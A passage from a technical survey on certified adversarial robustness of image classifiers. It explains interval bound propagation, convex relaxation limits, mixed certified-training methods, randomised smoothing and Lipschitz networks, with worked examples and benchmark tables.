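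The networks that researchers train for certification have grown much less. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, as do the recent papers it compares with. Its method combines an IBP loss with PGD attacks and the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher network, and takes about as much computation as IBP and PGD training together. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its certified error was 64.2%, less than 3 points lower than CROWN-IBP's in 2019. Progress was greater on Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 1/255, where its certified error was 71.8%, compared with 80.2% for plain IBP.

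The teachers had the same seven-layer architecture, but a modern verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried on each teacher, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Training bounds now take so little compute that computation alone does not explain why certified networks have stayed small.

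## Why bounds loosen with network size, and why loose bounds can train better

Bounds that are quick to compute do not help if they are too loose to prove anything. Sound bounds tend to get looser as a network gets wider and deeper. Yet training on interval bounds, the loosest of the common bounds, has often produced the networks with the highest certified accuracy. Most leading methods now train on a mixture of interval bounds and attacks.

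### How slack builds up

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give three reasons why layer-by-layer relaxations are loose. These relaxations replace each unstable ReLU with a triangle, treat units in the same layer separately, and compute each layer's ranges from the ranges before it. Slack in an early layer therefore widens every later range, which enlarges the triangles there and makes more ReLUs look unstable.

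In a rough calculation with random weights, interval bounds loosen moderately with width and exponentially with depth. The network has no ReLUs, one input, one output and a hidden layer of 100 units, and every weight is +1 or −1 at random. Its output is the input multiplied by a sum of 100 random signs. Most of the signs cancel, so the sum is typically about 10, the square root of 100. Interval arithmetic adds the magnitudes instead and gives 100, so the interval is about ten times too wide. With a second hidden layer of 100 units it is about a hundred times too wide, and with a third about a thousand times. Doubling the width of every hidden layer multiplies the looseness by only √2 per hidden layer.

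### The convex relaxation barrier

For a single ReLU, no convex relaxation is tighter than the triangle. Salman and colleagues asked how loose the bounds remain when the triangle relaxation is solved exactly, using the tightest range it can give for every hidden unit. They proved that approaches based on the original problem and on its dual have the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. This barrier applies to Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN and every other method that relaxes one layer at a time in this way.

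For each image, reaching the limit takes two linear programs per hidden unit, one for each end of its range, and then one per rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of the results on MNIST, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact search was limited to an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives the range it established.

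| Network trained on | ε | Error found by PGD | Error by exact search | Best layer-wise relaxation | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
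| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the seven settings where Salman and colleagues tested networks trained without the bound, the best relaxation closed between 3% and 36% of the gap between PGD and the fast bound. Weak attacks cannot explain all of the remaining gap. For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the exact search proved that the error was at most 34.37%, so even the best relaxation's bound was at least 27 percentage points too high.

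By contrast, for a network trained on the bound, the best relaxation at ε = 0.3 came within a third of a percentage point of the true error. However, this network was of little practical use because it misclassified 39% of clean images.

They also compared the smallest perturbation PGD needed to fool a network to the largest radius the relaxations could certify, using ten images from each dataset and including convolutional networks. On MNIST, the PGD perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius for ordinary and PGD-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger for all the networks.

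Methods outside this framework, such as the semidefinite relaxation described earlier, can do better. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still treating one neuron at a time. It relaxes the ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it, so each relaxation involves all of the neuron's inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast version produced better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

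### What interval-certified networks can compute

The barrier applies to a given network, but a trainer can choose among networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The small network used earlier to illustrate the convex bounds shows how this is possible. Its margin was 0.8 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum was 0.3, but intervals gave −0.2. A different network computes exactly the same function:

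$$m(x) \;=\; 0.3 + \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - \max(0,\,x)\big)$$

Here the inner unit lies between 0 and 1, so the outer unit's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and its output between 0 and 0.5. The margin therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.8. These intervals are exact because this version has no two units that the bound could wrongly treat as moving in opposite directions.

The same expressive power extends to the best triangle relaxation, whose bounds are never looser than interval bounds. But the theorem only shows that suitable networks exist, not how large they must be or whether gradient descent can find them.

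### The paradox of certified training

In practice, training with a tighter relaxation often produces a worse network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that this would not happen if training always found the best weights, because a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does on the same network.

They trained small networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation certifies on an ordinary MNIST network across a range of radii, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps the exact linear relation for stable ones, so it is strictly tighter than IBP. DeepZ is the same relaxation as Wong and Kolter's. For the CROWN-IBP row, they used that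 bound throughout training, without the usual shift to pure IBP.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss has jumps | High sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | No | 74.0% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 57.0% | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 70.5% | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 64.2% | 69.8% | 22.8% |
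| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 57.3% | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, losing only to CROWN-IBP on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.7 points.

However, these experiments used only large radii, and the paradox is weaker at small ones. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 9 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found the same dependence on radius in 2026, when they let an optimiser choose how much weight to keep on the tighter bound at the end of training. High weights worked best at 2/255, and weights near zero worked best at 8/255.

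### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties that make a loss hard to minimise with gradients. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump.

They give an example with an input x between −1 and 1, a single trainable number w and the output max(0, x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that value. For w up to 0, CROWN uses the flat lower edge of the triangle, which also gives a bound of 1. Just above 0, where the unit's range becomes mostly positive, CROWN switches to the sloping edge and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1. Its gradient points towards larger w, even though lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable, but IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

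The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the final bound as a function of δ. For IBP and hBox, this function is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use slopes of u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ, so the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. With M units per layer and B + 1 hidden layers, the degree can reach 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹ in the worst case, or 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. A loss of this kind can have many local optima. In one example, gradient steps on the DeepZ bound got stuck at a poor local optimum, while steps on the looser IBP bound reached a better value.

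The best evidence that discontinuity can hurt training comes from deliberately damaged versions of IBP. One version widens every interval by a constant ω on each side before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous. Another widens the intervals by a smaller amount that jumps up and down as the weights change, so its bounds are tighter but its loss is discontinuous. On the convolutional MNIST network, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy at ω = 1. The discontinuous version reached 81.8% with few jumps but averaged only 57.0% with the most frequent jumps, and results varied greatly between seeds. At ω = 0.01, where the jumps were tiny, all versions scored between 85% and 87%.

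The same experiment shows that looseness itself is harmful, so IBP seems to train well despite its looseness. Ordinary IBP reached 86.8%, and a continuous widening of the intervals lowered this to 82.0% at ω = 0.5 and 73.4% at ω = 2.

The size of the jumps may also explain why tight bounds work better at small radii. If the input in the CROWN example ranges from −ε to ε instead of −1 to 1, the jump at w = 0 has height ε, so it shrinks with the radius.

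The evidence for sensitivity is weaker because no experiment varied it separately. The two properties also don't predict the ranking of the methods. CROWN-IBP has both faults, yet on the fully connected MNIST network it beat hBox and DeepZ, which have one each. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between the properties depends on the setting. They also tried many relaxations modified to remove one fault or the other, but most of the changes made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

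If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a Gaussian, which turns a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow.

### Propagation tightness

Difficult losses explain why tight relaxations give disappointing results, but they don't explain how intervals can certify 87% of MNIST images when they are nearly useless on an ordinary network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies how training changes the network so that interval bounds become tighter. It measures propagation tightness, which compares the smallest possible box around a network's outputs with the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that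 IBP is exact.

In a linear network, interval bounds are exact when all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For example, suppose one input feeds two hidden units with weight 1 each, and the output adds the first unit and subtracts half of the second. Changing the input by 1 changes the output by 0.5, but interval bounds add the sizes of the two effects and allow a change of 1.5, so the tightness is 1/3. If the output added half of the second unit instead, both figures would be 1.5 and the tightness would be 1.

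Training on intervals therefore favours weights whose effects do not cancel. This restricts the network, which is consistent with the low clean accuracy of IBP-trained networks. In Melis and colleagues' summary of the finding, IBP-based training improves propagation tightness, while other training methods do not.

Mao, Müller and colleagues also measured how tightness depends on the size of CNN7, the field's usual seven-layer convolutional network. Extra width and depth both add capacity and reduce tightness, but training needs less regularisation to make up for width than for depth. They trained networks from half to 16 times the standard width, and widening improved certified accuracy in every setting. Their results for depth agree with the field's preference for seven layers.

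Kaulen and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with networks of five, seven and nine layers and with narrow and wide versions of CNN7. The wide CNN7 did very well overall, but with SABR, described below, more than half of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy came from the standard CNN7. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

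### Training between the lower and upper bounds

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so a mixture of the two may be closer to it than either alone.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. A PGD attack first finds an adversarial example. SABR then places a box of radius τε around it, with τ between 0 and 1, and moves the box if necessary to keep it entirely inside the ball. The training loss is the IBP loss over this box. The method reduces to ordinary IBP training at τ = 1 and to PGD training at τ = 0.

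In the original version of the small network, suppose an attack stops at x = 0.7 and the box around that point has radius 0.1. The first unit then lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so interval bounds give a lowest margin of 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.1. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.3 than the −0.2 that interval bounds give for the whole ball.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted sum of the two losses:

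$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} \;=\; \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}}$$

A larger α makes the network easier to certify, and a smaller one usually improves clean accuracy.

Neither the MTL-IBP loss nor the SABR loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. On the small network, the loss is 0.55 at the true minimum margin, 0.80 at the interval bound, and 0.37 at the point where an attack from x = −0.5 gets stuck. With α = 0.3, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.50, which is below the true maximum of 0.55. SABR would place its box around −0.5, where the margin is 0.8 throughout, so its loss would be 0.37.

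This does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier computes a sound bound over the whole ball after training, when the weights are fixed. That bound is valid however the weights were chosen.

Networks that keep more clean accuracy are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The IBP network had 57.5% accuracy under attack, and CROWN alone certified 53.2%. The MTL-IBP network had 68.8% under attack, but CROWN certified only 50.1%. In the original paper, certifying 63.2% for MTL-IBP required a complete verifier. Verifying the best MTL-IBP networks from the tuning study described below took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same conclusions.

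### How much the newer methods have gained

Most papers on certified training report one hand-tuned configuration per method, so a new method can appear better because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the main methods in one library and tuned them by grid search, with up to 250 evaluations. Certified accuracy generally rose, and at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the gap between old and new methods nearly disappeared. IBP and SABR both reached 35.3%, and MTL-IBP reached 35.4%.

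Kaulen and colleagues objected that CTBench still tuned each method towards a single trade-off, usually one that favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which raising one of the two accuracies lowers the other. A Bayesian optimiser chose learning rates, schedules, training radii and loss weights over 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. Quick, incomplete verification guided the search, and a complete verifier then checked some of the best configurations.

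The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. The retuned rows show the point that Kaulen and colleagues chose from each front for comparison with CTBench. The last row shows the 2026 method of Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
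| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

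Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress has been much smaller than the literature suggests, especially at large radii. At radius 8/255, retuned IBP matches MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and trails it in clean accuracy by 3.2 points, down from 5.8. At 2/255, retuning cuts CROWN-IBP's deficit in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 3.6. Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped.

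At small radii, though, the mixed methods have clearly improved on plain IBP. After retuning, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is more than 8 points higher than IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 9 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet, and its clean accuracy is also much higher. SABR tends to do best when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

All the retuned figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's practice of tuning on the test set. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set, the fronts were almost always worse, and at 2/255 they were worse throughout. The search also trained each configuration only once, so lucky runs could enter the front. With three seeds per configuration, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, so Kaulen and colleagues treat differences smaller than that as insignificant.

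That threshold matters for AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues. It keeps the weighted sum of MTL-IBP but replaces the PGD loss with a comparison to the adversarially trained teacher:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} \;=\; \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The attack targets the student, which learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the margin up without limit. The teacher's probabilities give the margin a finite target. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes, the target margin between those classes is log 9, or about 2.2.

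Melis and colleagues reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network easy to verify.

AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet exceeded the best earlier published results for ReLU networks by 0.3 to 0.5 points, within the variation that Kaulen and colleagues found between seeds. The closest competitor was CC-DIST, an earlier method that trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT led by an average of 3.5 points in certified accuracy and trailed by 1.7 in clean accuracy. But they had chosen most of those settings for AD-CERT. At 2/255, CC-DIST reached 59.8% in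 this comparison, nearly 5 points below its published result.

Tuning seems to matter at least as much as the teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and nearly the same clean accuracy, though its settings came from a search on the test set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all these ReLU networks have certified accuracy close to 35%. Melis and colleagues list 40.4% for SortNet, whose architecture limits how much its output can change when its input changes.

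## Randomised smoothing, Lipschitz networks and distributional robustness

The certified methods described so far work out, layer by layer, how a perturbation could affect a network. Randomised smoothing avoids that calculation by replacing the network's prediction with a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. A Lipschitz network avoids it because its weights limit how fast its output can change. Distributional robustness replaces the fixed ball around each image with a penalty on how far the adversary moves the images.

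### A majority vote under Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

$$g(x) \;=\; \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and g returns the class that f chooses most often. A small perturbation only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy images, so it cannot much change how often f chooses each class, even if f's predictions vary sharply between nearby images.

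Suppose f chooses class A with probability p, greater than 1/2, when the noise is centred on x. The guarantee has to hold for the base classifier that loses votes for A fastest when an adversary shifts the centre by δ. That classifier assigns A to points that are common under the original noise but rare under the shifted noise. The ratio of the two densities changes only along the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side. The noise along δ is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For A to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the shift, A has probability

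$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the radius

$$R \;=\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. If the runner-up's probability q is also known, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2. This gives the same value when q = 1 − p and a larger one when several classes share the remaining probability.

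Lecuyer and colleagues earlier certified smoothed classifiers with tools from differential privacy, but their radius was smaller. Cohen and colleagues proved that their own radius cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed prediction changes. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

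The certified radius shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a useless classifier that chooses the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. Smoothing still certifies all of its predictions.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure has four steps:

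1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Separate samples are necessary because the winner of the first vote may have won partly by luck, and counting those votes again would inflate its share.

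If A receives 80,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p is about 0.796, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.41. With only 1,000 copies and 800 votes for A, the bound would be about 0.758 and the radius 0.35.

Certifying a large radius takes many more samples. Even when all n copies vote for A, the best lower bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/n. This gives a radius of about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies, 3.8σ for 100,000, and 4.3σ for a million. Going much further therefore requires a larger σ, which makes the noisy images harder to classify.

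### Why the cost moves to prediction time

The theorem holds for any f, but f has to classify noisy images well for the radius to be useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with Gaussian noise added. This does not require computing an attack or a bound, so a training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, and the network can have any size or architecture.

Randomised smoothing saves computation in training but needs a lot of it at prediction time. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network took 15 seconds on one GPU, and certifying one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network took 110 seconds. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about a billion forward passes. If a training step counts as three forward passes, that is 67 times the computation of training for 100 epochs. At 110 seconds each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation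 images would take one GPU 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them.

Prediction without certification needs far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even. The sampled classifier would then often abstain, although the exact smoothed classifier would still return the same class.

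The guarantee is also only probabilistic. With a failure rate of up to 0.1% per image, a million certificates could include as many as 1,000 false ones.

The table shows the ImageNet results with the best σ for each radius. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of l2 size 1 could change a single pixel value by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

| l2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
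|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the dual bound trained by random projections, using the same small residual network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the over-regularisation described earlier, since smoothing leaves the base classifier free to use all its weights.

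### Why l-infinity guarantees weaken with dimension

A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by ε has an l2 length of ε√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and certifying 8/255 in the l-infinity norm requires R = 1.74. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is 388 and the required R is 12.2. With 100,000 samples the certified l2 radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full pixel range. An l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet corresponds to an l-infinity radius of a third of one grey level.

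Other noise distributions do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel value. They proved that for p above 2 the largest certifiable lp radius shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}$$

In the l-infinity norm, the upper limit on the certified radius is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Noise drawn uniformly from an l-infinity ball has a worse upper limit, proportional to 1/d. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), researchers have analysed this decline with dimension in depth but done little to remedy it.

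A theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the certified l2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise, where d is the input dimension. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is about 5σ in any dimension, because the noise has a typical length of σ√d and the √d cancels. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites the theorem and concludes that the certified radius diminishes as d grows, but this does not follow from the theorem for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ.

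Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a 4 × 4 block, averaging each block cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ and R can be four times larger. Since √d is also four times larger, higher resolution by itself need not change the l-infinity radius, R/√d.

### Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model

An ordinary pretrained classifier fails on images with as much noise as randomised smoothing adds. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network that tries to recover the clean image, in front of the classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined. The certificate covers this combination but does not cover the pretrained classifier on its own.

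The 2020 method required a denoiser trained for the purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model instead, an image generator trained to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. A diffusion model's training inputs have the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·η, where η is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. A smoothing image x + ση has this form after multiplication by √a, provided that

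$$a \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

and both use the same pixel scale. With σ = 0.5, a is 0.8, so the user multiplies the noisy image by 0.89 and gives it to the model at the step where a = 0.8.

The 2022 paper reports higher certified accuracy than any earlier method for l2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The method doesn't require training a robust network, so better generators and classifiers can improve the certificates directly. But each of the 100,000 noisy copies must pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, which makes certification even slower.

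### From a limit on each layer's gain to a radius

Smoothing works because noise limits how quickly the vote can change. If p(x) is the probability of class A at x, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Lipschitz networks get a similar limit from their weights, so they need no sampling.

A function F is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r moves its output by at most Lr. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, explain how the constant L gives a certificate. Let y be the class with the highest score and j a rival. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the l2 distance that the whole score vector moves, because the vector (1, −1) that computes this difference has length √2. A perturbation δ therefore lowers the margin by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change within

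$$R \;=\; \frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

If L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.6, the radius is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35, or about 90/255. One forward pass gives both the prediction and a deterministic certificate.

Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant. The simplest upper bound on it is the product of the layers' gains. A linear layer's gain is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's gain is 1. This bound is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a gain of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such pairs would give a bound of about a million for a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

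Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this waste, because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any stack of them has a gain of exactly 1, which the product bound gives correctly. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep matrices orthogonal or nearly so:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls each matrix W towards orthogonality, but does not guarantee that it gets there.
- A fixed formula turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is a rotation whose angle the optimiser can choose freely. Training has to compute the formula and its gradient at every step.
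- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and only take steps that keep it orthogonal.

The activation function also affects how much of its allowed gain a network can use. A ReLU wastes some of it because discarding negative values shrinks many differences. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort their units in pairs or take absolute values, which preserves the length of the gradient. Attention layers are harder to include because they multiply the input by functions of itself, so their gain has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

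### Training for a margin

In an ordinary network, a large margin is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a ResNet-56 whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot raise its margins by scaling up its weights, so its loss has to encourage large margins directly. A common choice subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. For ε = 36/255, the correct class's score must then lead by at least 0.2, the margin required for a certificate at that radius. Training needs no attack, and most of the extra computation goes into keeping the weights orthogonal.

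The constraint lowers clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about why. *LiST* (2026) argues that a rigid limit often makes a network less expressive and prevents it from producing large margins. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images robustly. The main difficulty is therefore classifying new images robustly, which they think depends mainly on the amount of training data. There are theoretical results on both sides. Stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value function without losing gradient length. However, Brau and colleagues report that Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The case of several outputs, which classifiers need, remains open.

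### More parameters and generated images

Most Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and in earlier attempts to enlarge them, results soon stopped improving. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to the computation needed to maintain orthogonality. They multiply each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small update. Because large networks train with small learning rates, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

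The shortened series leaves a small error. Hu and colleagues keep only terms up to the square when a step is small enough. For a 2 × 2 rotation at the upper limit of that range, each step stretches vectors by about two parts in ten million. This error can accumulate over many steps, so they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each epoch.

LipNeXt also removes convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves the length of every input only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

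The table shows how LipNeXt performed with more parameters and with extra training images from a diffusion model. The last three columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at different l2 radii.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
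| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the parameters lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Generated images added 11.6 points at 108/255 with the network size unchanged, which supports Prach and Lampert's view that data is the main limit on CIFAR-10. With the generated images included, doubling the parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9.

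These radii are small. An l2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees only an l-infinity radius of less than one grey level, so the percentages can't be compared with certified accuracy at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

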